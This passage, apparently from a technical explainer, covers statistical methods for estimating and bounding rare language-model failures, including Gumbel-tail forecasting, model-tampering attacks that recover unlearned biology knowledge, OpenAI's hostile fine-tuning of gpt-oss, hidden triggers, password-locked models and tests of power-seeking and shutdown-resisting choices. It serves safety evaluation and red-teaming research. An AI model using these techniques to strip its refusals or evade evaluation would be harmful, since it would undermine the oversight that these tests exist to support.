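| 2 | 1,719 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 8,118 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 33.5% | 0.034% |

The whole run used 3,700 prompts. Plain random sampling with the same number of prompts would produce about one such answer on average, which is too few for a useful estimate.

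These percentages describe RareTrap's random prompts, not messages that people wrote. A safety filter at Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to ordinary use. The percentages also depend heavily on the choice of second model. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built with its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93% of those built with a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore caution that their probabilities do not estimate how often the failure occurs in deployment. A developer can use them to compare models on the same prompts, but not to bound the rate in deployment, because the density ratio is unknown.

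The researchers compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four experiments, and each time the average of five RareTrap runs fell inside the plain-sampling interval. They claim accuracy only within the range these comparisons cover. They also note that ties, such as many answers of identical length, can bias the estimate at each stage.

Subset simulation depends on prompts that cause severe failures being similar to prompts that cause milder ones. For example, a prompt that produces an 8,000-token answer is a reasonable place to start looking for one that produces 20,000. But a trigger phrase that works only when typed exactly has no similar prompts that cause milder failures, so the earlier stages can't guide the search towards it. The prompts that survive each stage may even lead away from it, and the final estimate will leave that failure out.

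### Estimating without finding a failure

All three methods work only if the failure occurs at some point in the run. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem of low-probability estimation to language models and asked, among other questions, whether a tester can estimate a failure's probability without the failure ever occurring. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, for inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution, when the probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

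Such tiny probabilities matter because deployment inputs may differ greatly from test inputs. Suppose a developer tests on a distribution broad enough that every possible input could appear, but some inputs are a million times as common in deployment as in testing. The developer would need a test failure rate below 1 in a billion to bound the deployment failure rate at 0.1% using the transfer formula.

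Wu and Hilton studied three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a "failure" when the model's most likely next token was one particular token, such as a certain word after a string of random Spanish. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions to establish the true probabilities, and for each distribution selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities from roughly 65,000 inputs.

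Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and apply importance sampling. The first treats each position in the input separately and makes words that are likely to raise the token's score more common there. It finds these words using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the score. The second adapts an existing jailbreaking algorithm to take a random walk through whole inputs, changing one word at a time.

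The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution would give the target token the highest score. It therefore doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. The simpler version assumes that the gap between the token's score and the highest score follows a normal distribution. The better version splits each set of activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part.

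Suppose a token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the token's probability is 1 in 100 million, and 65,000 inputs will almost certainly not produce it. But they will contain six or seven extreme examples of each part. Pairing every first part with every second part therefore produces the token in about 42 of 4.2 billion pairs, which matches the true probability. The weakness is the independence assumption. If the second part is extreme in 1% of the cases where the first is, the true probability is 1 in a million, and the estimate is 100 times too low. The 65,000 inputs would have only about a 6% chance of including an example that reveals the mistake.

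Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a loss of *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
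| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Input search, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Input search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Input search did better, but Wu and Hilton point out that it must fail whenever the search can't find an input that produces the rare output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a fixed-length code that looks random. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the chance of that code by treating the output as random. Inputs that activate a well-hidden trigger in a model could be similarly hard to find.

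Another practical problem is that the loss is infinite when a method returns zero, as input search often does for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets users set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

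They repeated the comparison without the adjustment and added a new estimator. Like subset simulation, it raises a threshold in stages, but it moves through activations rather than prompts. The ranking depended on how the loss weighted underestimates against overestimates. When the two counted about equally, the new estimator ranked first on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method overtook the new estimator because it usually overestimates.

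Overestimates are safer than underestimates for someone who needs an upper bound, but a method that tends to overestimate can still underestimate a particular failure. The new estimator was more accurate on average but still produced some severe underestimates, especially on strings of hexadecimal digits, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tail of the activation distribution. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of 1 in a billion is expected to appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

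All of these results come from tiny models and concern single tokens, which a developer could filter out if they were dangerous. Nobody has yet shown that activation extrapolation works for a harm that takes a paragraph to write, such as a letter that discloses a diagnosis.

### Precise estimates that miss a failure mode

The proposal that makes the assistant leak in 20% of samples gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000. Suppose the assistant also leaks when a user pastes in a long email thread, and that leaks of this kind occur in 1 in 10,000 real conversations. The proposal almost never generates pasted threads, so a run of 1,000 samples still gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of 6%. The true rate is 11 in 100,000, which is 11 times the estimate.

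The estimate is still unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many runs. Suppose the proposal produces one of these leaks once in a million samples. Its weight is then 0.0001 / 0.000001, or 100. In 99.9% of runs no such leak appears, and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000. In the remaining 0.1%, one appears and adds 100/1,000 to the estimate, bringing it to about 10%, roughly 900 times too high. The average over all runs is exactly 11 in 100,000. But an operator makes only one run, and its estimate will almost certainly be too low. The confidence interval doesn't reveal this error, because it reflects only the variation among the weights in that run.

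An upper bound also requires assuming a limit on the weights. By the transfer formula, the true rate is at most the largest weight of any failing case times the failure rate under the proposal. With 200 leaks in 1,000 samples, the failure rate under the proposal is at most about 22% at 95% confidence. If the largest weight of any leak were 0.00005, the bound would be 1.1 in 100,000, which is both sound and tight. But the pasted threads have a weight of 100, so that assumption is false.

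Mixing ordinary cases into the proposal caps the weights. If a tenth of the samples come from the original distribution, as in some of Kim and colleagues' runs, no weight can exceed 10. But only about 100 of 1,000 samples are then ordinary conversations, and the chance that they include a pasted-thread leak is 1%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 300,000 samples. Mixing at each token, as Angell and colleagues propose, limits the weights much less because the caps for each token multiply. With equal shares of the two models, the weight is at most 2 for one token but can reach about a million over twenty.

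Without some knowledge of where the failures are, no proposal distribution is guaranteed to make them more common. The probabilities in any distribution add up to 100%, so a proposal that makes some conversations more common must make others rarer, and the unknown failures may be among those.

Several checks can expose a missed failure mode. The most direct is to calculate the weights of failures from other sources, such as user complaints or attacks by hired testers. A single complaint about a pasted thread would have a weight of 100, which would show that the proposal doesn't cover this kind of leak. The tester can also build a second proposal from a different set of failures. If the two estimates disagree by more than their standard errors allow, at least one is wrong. However, two proposals that miss the same failures will agree.

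Another common check is whether the weights of all samples, including passes, average 1. This reveals a proposal that misses a large part of ordinary use. It wouldn't reveal the missing leaks, because they make up only 0.01% of conversations and omitting them would only lower the average from 1 to 0.9999.

Plain sampling is slower but doesn't depend on the proposal. If the estimate of 1 in 100,000 were right, 30,000 ordinary conversations would have a 26% chance of containing a leak. At the true rate, the chance is 96%, with about three leaks expected. If all 30,000 pass, the operator can still only bound the leak rate at 1 in 10,000. The lower figure of 1 in 100,000 would remain an estimate that covers only the kinds of leak the proposal can produce.

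## Forecasting the worst case at larger scale

Suppose the operator tests the assistant on 1,000 conversations and then releases it to users who will hold a million. The release can go much worse than the test, first because a million conversations contain rarer kinds of input. If one conversation in 100,000 includes a pasted hospital letter, a random test of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such letter, while the release will include about ten. Second, small chances of failure accumulate over many conversations. An input that causes a leak in one answer out of 10,000 will almost certainly pass a test that samples a single answer, but many such inputs together make a leak likely.

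Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, try to predict how much worse the worst case will be after release than in testing. For every test input, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a bad answer to that input. These probabilities are informative even if none of the sampled answers was bad. The highest of them tend to grow at a steady pace as testers add inputs, so the trend from a small test can be extended to a large deployment.

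### Three measures of deployment risk

Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be *n* random inputs from deployment. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among them, max *e*(*xᵢ*). It matters most when users can find a bad prompt and repeat or share it.

Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ. With τ at 50%, it includes only inputs that elicit the behaviour more than half the time.

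Aggregate risk, as before, is the chance of at least one failure when the system answers each input once. It can be high even if no single input is very dangerous.

The forecasts of worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk all depend on one curve. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one input in *n* reaches or exceeds, so that *Q*(100) is the threshold for the top 1%. The worst-query risk is *Q*(*n*), and the behaviour frequency is 1/*n*, where *Q*(*n*) = τ. To forecast aggregate risk, the researchers simulate a deployment, taking ordinary inputs from the test results and the rarest ones from the extended curve.

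### Extending the tail

The researchers call their way of extending the curve the Gumbel-tail method:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each of the *m* test inputs.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Higher scores mean higher risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share of all inputs that would score above each one (the survival probability, *S*). For the *i*-th highest score this is about *i*/(*m* + 1).
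4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, by least squares.
5. Find the score at which the line reaches *S* = 1/*n*, and convert it back with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line in these units means −ln *p* falls by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. The conversion also keeps every forecast below 100%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Its central theorem, which *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) states in full, concerns the largest of many independent draws from one distribution. If the maximum settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape is one of three: Fréchet for heavy tails, Weibull for tails with a hard upper limit, and Gumbel in between. The upper tail of a Gumbel distribution falls off exponentially, which gives the straight line.

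The theorem doesn't determine which of the three limits applies to a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by comparing drawing more inputs to optimising for longer in training, where a model's error falls by a steady factor as computing power grows. Even a Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee that a straight-line forecast is accurate. Normally distributed scores have a Gumbel limit, but their tail keeps bending away from any straight line, so the forecast would be too high.

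Suppose a test of the assistant puts the top 1% threshold at 1 in a million and the top 0.1% threshold at 1 in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the method assumes that it will fall by the same factor each time the top fraction shrinks another tenfold. For simplicity, this example draws the line through two points instead of fitting it to ten.

| Inputs | −ln *p* at the threshold | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
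|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | 74% |

The last column assumes that all the elicitation probabilities follow the line, and averages over which inputs are drawn. An ordinary test of 1,000 inputs with one answer each would find no failures 99.9% of the time. A million uses would still produce at least one failure about three times in four, although the riskiest input among them would fail only about 6.5% of the time. The behaviour frequency at a threshold of 10% would be about one input in 2.6 million.

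### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments test requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 different prompts. For each prompt, the researchers computed the probability that a model would answer with one specified sentence containing a key fact. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

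They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so relies mostly on ordinary inputs. They also used both methods to predict misaligned choices, described below. The table gives the average logarithmic error as a factor, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
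| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 19 | 330 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 11 | 12,500 |

For worst-query risk on dangerous substances, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The typical error was a factor of 47. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, because few answers match a specified sentence word for word, so an error by a large factor could still be small in absolute terms. The typical error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to 22 with 1,000.

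The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger.

The behaviour-frequency experiments covered only cases where so few prompts exceeded the threshold that the test was expected to include fewer than one, so the test alone would have given no warning. They used the probability of a single keyword instead of the whole sentence. For aggregate risk, the researchers simulated up to 500,000 uses by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts, which slightly understates the risk in the largest simulations.

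The probability of one specified sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for the keyword. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest in deployment. When a prompt with a probability above 50% appeared only in deployment, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. Sampling this many answers takes a lot of compute, although the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues would reduce the amount needed.

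The experiments on misaligned choices provide limited evidence about agents because the model only answered questions and took no actions. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not match behaviour on open-ended prompts. When no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, the typical forecasting error rose to a factor of 1.5. The two methods did about equally well on scores combined over ten questions.

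### Why the forecast is not yet a bound

A forecast that is too low 34% of the time can't serve as a 95% upper bound. Better fitting would not solve this, because *Q*(*n*) is a threshold that one input in *n* is expected to exceed. Even if the operator knew the curve exactly, the worst of *n* inputs would exceed *Q*(*n*) 63% of the time.

The real forecasts were too low less often than that, partly because the fitting procedure is biased upwards. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) calculates this bias for a perfectly straight tail. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast matches the expected worst case for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the one being forecast. This gives some protection, but the operator can't rely on it, because a tail that bends upwards can easily outweigh the bias.

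A kind of input missing from the tests causes a larger forecasting error. In the hospital-letter example, the ten highest test scores would almost certainly all come from ordinary conversations, so a line through them contains no information about the letters. If the assistant repeats half of the letters, the true worst-query risk at a million conversations is at least 50%, whatever the line predicts.

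Schwarzer and Niekum found serious underestimates on real prompts too. They measured the probability that a model's reply to WildChat messages marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was typically too low at some deployment size. At the worst deployment size for each model, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models grew. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 test prompts and a wider set of scores, such as the length and toxicity of replies, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores.

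Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to a test set and 70% to a deployment set, then used extreme value theory to predict how likely the worst of a set of unseen requests was to exceed a given risk. But their deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of their test set, and a random split would put different wordings of the same request in both. The operator's million conversations are 1,000 times the size of its test and may include requests unlike any in it.

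### Adding a margin

A cautious evaluator can turn the forecast into an interval by allowing for each source of error, starting with chance in deployment. Even if the line is exactly right, the evaluator should read it at 20 million inputs to have a 95% chance of covering the worst of a million. In the worked example, this raises the figure from 6.5% to 20%.

The second is the slope of the line, which ten scores determine poorly. Let *z* be the tenth-highest score and *s* the average amount by which the nine higher scores exceed it. On a straight tail, *s* estimates how fast scores rise, with a standard error of about a third. The evaluator can use

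upper limit on the worst score = *z* + *k* × *s*,

with *k* large enough to cover the worst deployment score in 95% of repetitions. For a perfectly straight tail, *k* is the same whatever the model, so the evaluator can find it by simulation. With 1,000 test inputs and a million in deployment, *k* is about 19. In the example, *z* is −2.63 and *s* is 0.176, and the upper limit on worst-query risk is just over 60%.

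Using the 50 highest scores instead of ten would lower this limit to about 30%, but those scores span the top 5% of inputs, and the tail may not be straight over that whole range. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a lower threshold for the tail gives more data but a poorer approximation.

The third allowance is for the shape of the tail. Statisticians often fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Its shape parameter, ξ, is zero for a straight tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. The Gumbel-tail method sets ξ to zero instead of estimating it. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) quotes a formula by which the standard error of ξ near zero is about 1/√*k*, where *k* is now the number of scores above the threshold.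 With ten scores that is about 0.3, so they can't rule out a ξ of −0.3 or +0.3. In the example, the forecast for a million inputs would be 0.03% if ξ were −0.3 and 99.8% if it were +0.3.

A good fit doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of ξ either. Zhou scored the toxicity of language models' replies to 2,000 prompts and fitted a distribution to the top 100 scores. Adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The large positive values were also misleading, because the toxicity scores could not exceed 1 and piled up near that limit. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, all four models had estimates between −0.18 and 0. This is mildly encouraging for the Gumbel-tail method, which also converts probabilities before fitting, but the result comes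 from one dataset and a different conversion.

If the maximum density ratio between the test and deployment distributions is known, the evaluator can multiply the number of inputs by that ratio before reading the forecast off the fitted line. A ratio of 3.5 would raise the central forecast in the example from 6.5% to 11%. Schwarzer and Niekum, who derive a similar correction, warn that it doesn't guarantee an upper bound, because the fitted line may be wrong.

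Before a wide release, the evaluator can check the straight line by fitting it to 1,000 inputs and comparing its forecast with the results from another 10,000. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to update the forecast during deployment. These checks would reveal a tail that departs from the line early, but probably not a kind of input that appears once in a million conversations.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentle version of this training cut the squared forecast error to about a third and barely changed the model's ordinary answers. An earlier version reduced most of the replies they checked to strings of asterisks. The training requires scores from input sets as large as the deployment being forecast, so it is most useful to a developer who expects to make many forecasts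 of the same kind.

None of these margins covers attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's refusals, because the method treats deployment inputs as independent draws.

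## Searching for the worst case, with more access than users have

An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. Testers can do the same with a directed search, in which each result guides the next attempt. Suppose the assistant leaks only in conversations that combine four unrelated features, each present in one conversation in 30. Random sampling would need 810,000 conversations on average to find a leak. If each feature visibly brings the assistant closer to leaking, testers can look for the features one at a time, which takes about 120 conversations. If the assistant's behaviour doesn't change until all four are present, directed search is no faster than random sampling.

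The worst outcome found in a search shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. Defences that almost never failed on fixed test suites have later failed against testers who adapted to them. Defences meant to survive hostile retraining of a model have a similar record. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while other groups found that the best ones withstood several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but the review treats the outside results as clearly worse.

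### Finding the most likely failure

Almost any system fails in sufficiently contrived conditions. No driver can avoid a car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, so a search for any crash will turn up many that teach engineers little. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for the most likely failure instead. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

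The tests ran in a simulator, where chance entered through the manoeuvres that pilots made when they were not following an instruction. Let *x*ₜ be the manoeuvre at second *t* and *s*ₜ the situation at that moment. The search looks for the sequence of manoeuvres with the highest value of

*p*(*x*₀ given *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ given *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₘ given *s*ₘ),

among the sequences that end with two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The probabilities come from a statistical model of pilots' behaviour, which its developers built from radar records of US airspace.

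The researchers scored each simulated flight to guide the search. A near collision earns a fixed reward. Any other flight loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed, so missing by 600 feet scores better than missing by 3,000. The score also includes the logarithm of each manoeuvre's probability. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely near collision gets the highest score. A near collision that needs three manoeuvres with a probability of 10% each would outrank one that needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 0.01%. The algorithm runs more simulations on branches that have scored well, but keeps trying some that it has rarely visited.

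The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each, and found a near collision in 18 of them. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. Searches of 100 three-aircraft encounters found 25 near collisions. Some of these exposed a rare fault in which all three aircraft receive conflicting messages from one another. The development team already knew about the fault and was working on it. Random sampling found no near collisions in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

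The researchers started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the algorithm then chose the manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a failure rate. A later prototype came this close about 1.7 times in 10,000 in a large set of simulated encounters that MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied separately. The other 82 encounters don't support an upper bound either. Lee and colleagues explain that when a search finds no near collision, either none is possible from that starting position or the algorithm missed it. The search also could not find failures that the simulator leaves out, such as those caused by noisy sensors.

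A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for situations where only one fails. The researchers applied it to ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, with 2,700 encounters in each direction. They found near collisions that only ACAS X allowed from 10 starting positions, and ones that only TCAS allowed from 22. An operator could use the same approach to look for leaks introduced by a new version of the assistant.

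Testers should keep the probability term when searching for failures that ordinary users might trigger, because an operator will want to fix a leak that follows a common request before one that follows a bizarre one. They should drop the term when searching for failures that an attacker might trigger, because an attacker is willing to send a message that nobody else would write.

### Giving testers more than users have

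Testers can get from a search to an upper bound by using a relaxation, a test setting that allows everything the deployment allows, and more. They might switch off the assistant's output filter, read its stored instructions or make unlimited attempts. Let *M*(user) be the worst result that any user could obtain and *M*(test) the worst that anyone could obtain in the test setting. Every option open to a user is also open to a tester, so

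*M*(user) ≤ *M*(test).

This holds for severity and for an attacker's chance of success. But testers don't observe *M*(test). They observe *F*, the worst result they found, which may be well below it. The conclusion therefore needs a second premise, that the search came within some gap *g* of the test's own maximum:

*M*(user) ≤ *M*(test) ≤ *F* + *g*.

If the testers' best strategy succeeds 20% of the time and no strategy in the test could do more than 5 percentage points better, no user can exceed 25%. But if the size of that gap (*g*) is unknown, a user might succeed 60% of the time, even though the testers had far more access.

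Extra access is useful because it tends to make *g* smaller. A tester who has to get past a filter may spend weeks looking for a request that works, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. With the filter off, the tester can check directly whether the model will disclose the diagnosis at all. If it won't, keeping the diagnosis private depends less on the filter.

The first premise also needs checking, because a team can have privileged access and still lack something that users have. English-speaking testers who can read every stored instruction don't test how the assistant behaves in Portuguese, and a test that ends after one reply doesn't show how it behaves in a long conversation. Ten testers working for a week also spend less time than thousands of users over a year, so their extra access has to make up for the difference. Whether it does is a judgement about the search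 and doesn't follow logically from having more access.

### Tests that modify the model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. People who use a model through a company's website can't alter them, but the company's testers can. Since testers can also leave the weights alone, allowing both modified weights and any prompt is a relaxation of allowing only prompts. In practice, though, testers try a few modifications and then ask ordinary questions, so they have to find out by experiment whether the results are at least as bad as those the best prompts can produce.

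Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran that experiment on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They used eight methods of "unlearning", which try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. They saved the model at eight stages of each method and added one published model, for 65 models in total. They tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that only changed the prompt and six that changed the model, and measured the results with a multiple-choice biology test. The prompt attacks stood in for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

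The table gives the test scores for the original model and for four of the unlearning methods, using the most successful stage of each.

| Model | Score before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
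| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of retraining did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. As a harder check, the researchers compared retraining with a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had kept secret from team members outside the institute. Retraining matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. In a smaller experiment with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, retraining again tended to do better than prompts.

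These results support using weight modification as a cautious estimate, but not as a bound. The estimate was too low for five of the 65 models when the team faced an attack it had not seen. It was also too low for the original model, where a prompt attack reached 75% and the attacks on the model itself reached only 71%. The 65 models are also not separate trials, because most are successive stages of the same eight training runs and all derive from one small model. However, three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in the success of the eleven attacks, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses and gives some reason to expect the pattern to hold for new prompt attacks.

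Later work has repeated the argument more often than it has retested the numbers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) restates the point that tests using only prompts give a lower bound on the worst case. *TamperBench* (2026) combines attacks, defences and scoring rules in one toolkit, which should make such comparisons easier to repeat on other models. The review of open technical problems raises a difficulty for the second premise. Results depend heavily on the retraining set-up and data, testers lack the resources to try every combination, and no toolkit yet covers the full range of possible modifications. A tester who tries only a handful of set-ups may therefore fall well short of finding the worst case.

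### OpenAI's worst-case study of its open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify them, so testers who do the same have only the access that users will have. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They had OpenAI's own training software, data and expertise, which most attackers would lack.

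The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without much loss of ability. They then trained it in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared the results with those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

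In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training made no clear difference, and the model stayed below o3. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concludes in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the model did not reach High in either area, even after this training.

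The conclusion depends on the second premise, and Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they might have fallen short of the maximum. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, their software tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. On the other hand, they didn't retrain the other companies' open models they used for comparison, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overstated how much gpt-oss adds.

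METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It later judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. METR's main remaining concern was OpenAI's internal thresholds for High biological capability, which OpenAI said it had registered in advance but did not share or justify to METR. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained model scored about as well as o3 or worse, but can't check how far either model is from the High threshold. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and under a nondisclosure agreement it needed OpenAI's approval for the published text. METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request, but says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

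The 2026 review of open-weight models found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer has reported hostile retraining tests run before release. The risk management framework recommends making such tests a necessary step.

METR also notes that the study did not cover better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. A developer also can't recall published weights, so anyone with a copy can apply training methods developed after the study. A bound based on this study would therefore need to specify both the attacker's budget and how long the bound holds.

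### Measuring the search

The relaxation argument depends on how close testers come to the maximum, so an evaluator needs evidence about the testers as well as the system. The evaluator can get this evidence by planting failures and counting how many the testers find. For example, a colleague outside the test team could modify a copy of the assistant so that 20 different situations each make it disclose an invented fact. If the testers find 16 of these situations, their catch rate is 80%.

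The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many natural failures remain. Suppose testers with a catch rate of 80% find eight leaks that nobody planted. If natural leaks are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about ten in total and two are still missing. This estimate is rough. Even a team that finds all 20 planted leaks could, at 95% confidence, be missing up to 14% of leaks like them. For a worst-case bound, the evaluator should also look at which failures the testers missed. If a team finds all 19 minor planted leaks but misses the only medical one, its estimate of the worst case is poor despite a catch rate of 95%.

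A planted failure can also be a hidden skill, as in "password-locked" models, which researchers train to show some ability only when the prompt contains a password. Testers then try to bring out the ability without it. Che and colleagues' experiment serves a similar purpose, because they knew that the model scored 70% before unlearning. At the most successful stage of each of the eight unlearning methods, prompt attacks recovered 2% to 30% of the lost score. Attacks on the model itself recovered at least 70% for seven methods and 19% for the eighth, tamper attack resistance. That model could barely write fluent text, so it may have lost some of the knowledge for good. An evaluator who relied on prompts alone would have concluded that most of these models knew little about the subject.

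The main objection to this kind of measurement is that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. The people who plant them tend to know the same research as the people who look for them. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a test set of eight maliciously trained models and five harmless ones, which let the researchers count false alarms as well as detections. All eight malicious models reproduce published examples, so success on them may not carry over to unpublished kinds of tampering. Planted behaviour may also be shallower, because brief extra training can add or hide a behaviour, whereas a natural failure may come from patterns the model learned throughout training.

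If the testers catch 80% of planted leaks but only 40% of natural ones, the eight natural leaks they found imply a total of 20, so 12 are still missing, not the two implied by the catch rate for planted leaks. An evaluator can reduce this risk by planting failures that users discovered in earlier versions after the testers had missed them, since those were natural and evidently hard to find. The evaluator can also treat the catch rate for planted failures as optimistic, because a high rate doesn't prove that a search is strong, although a low one can show that it is weak.

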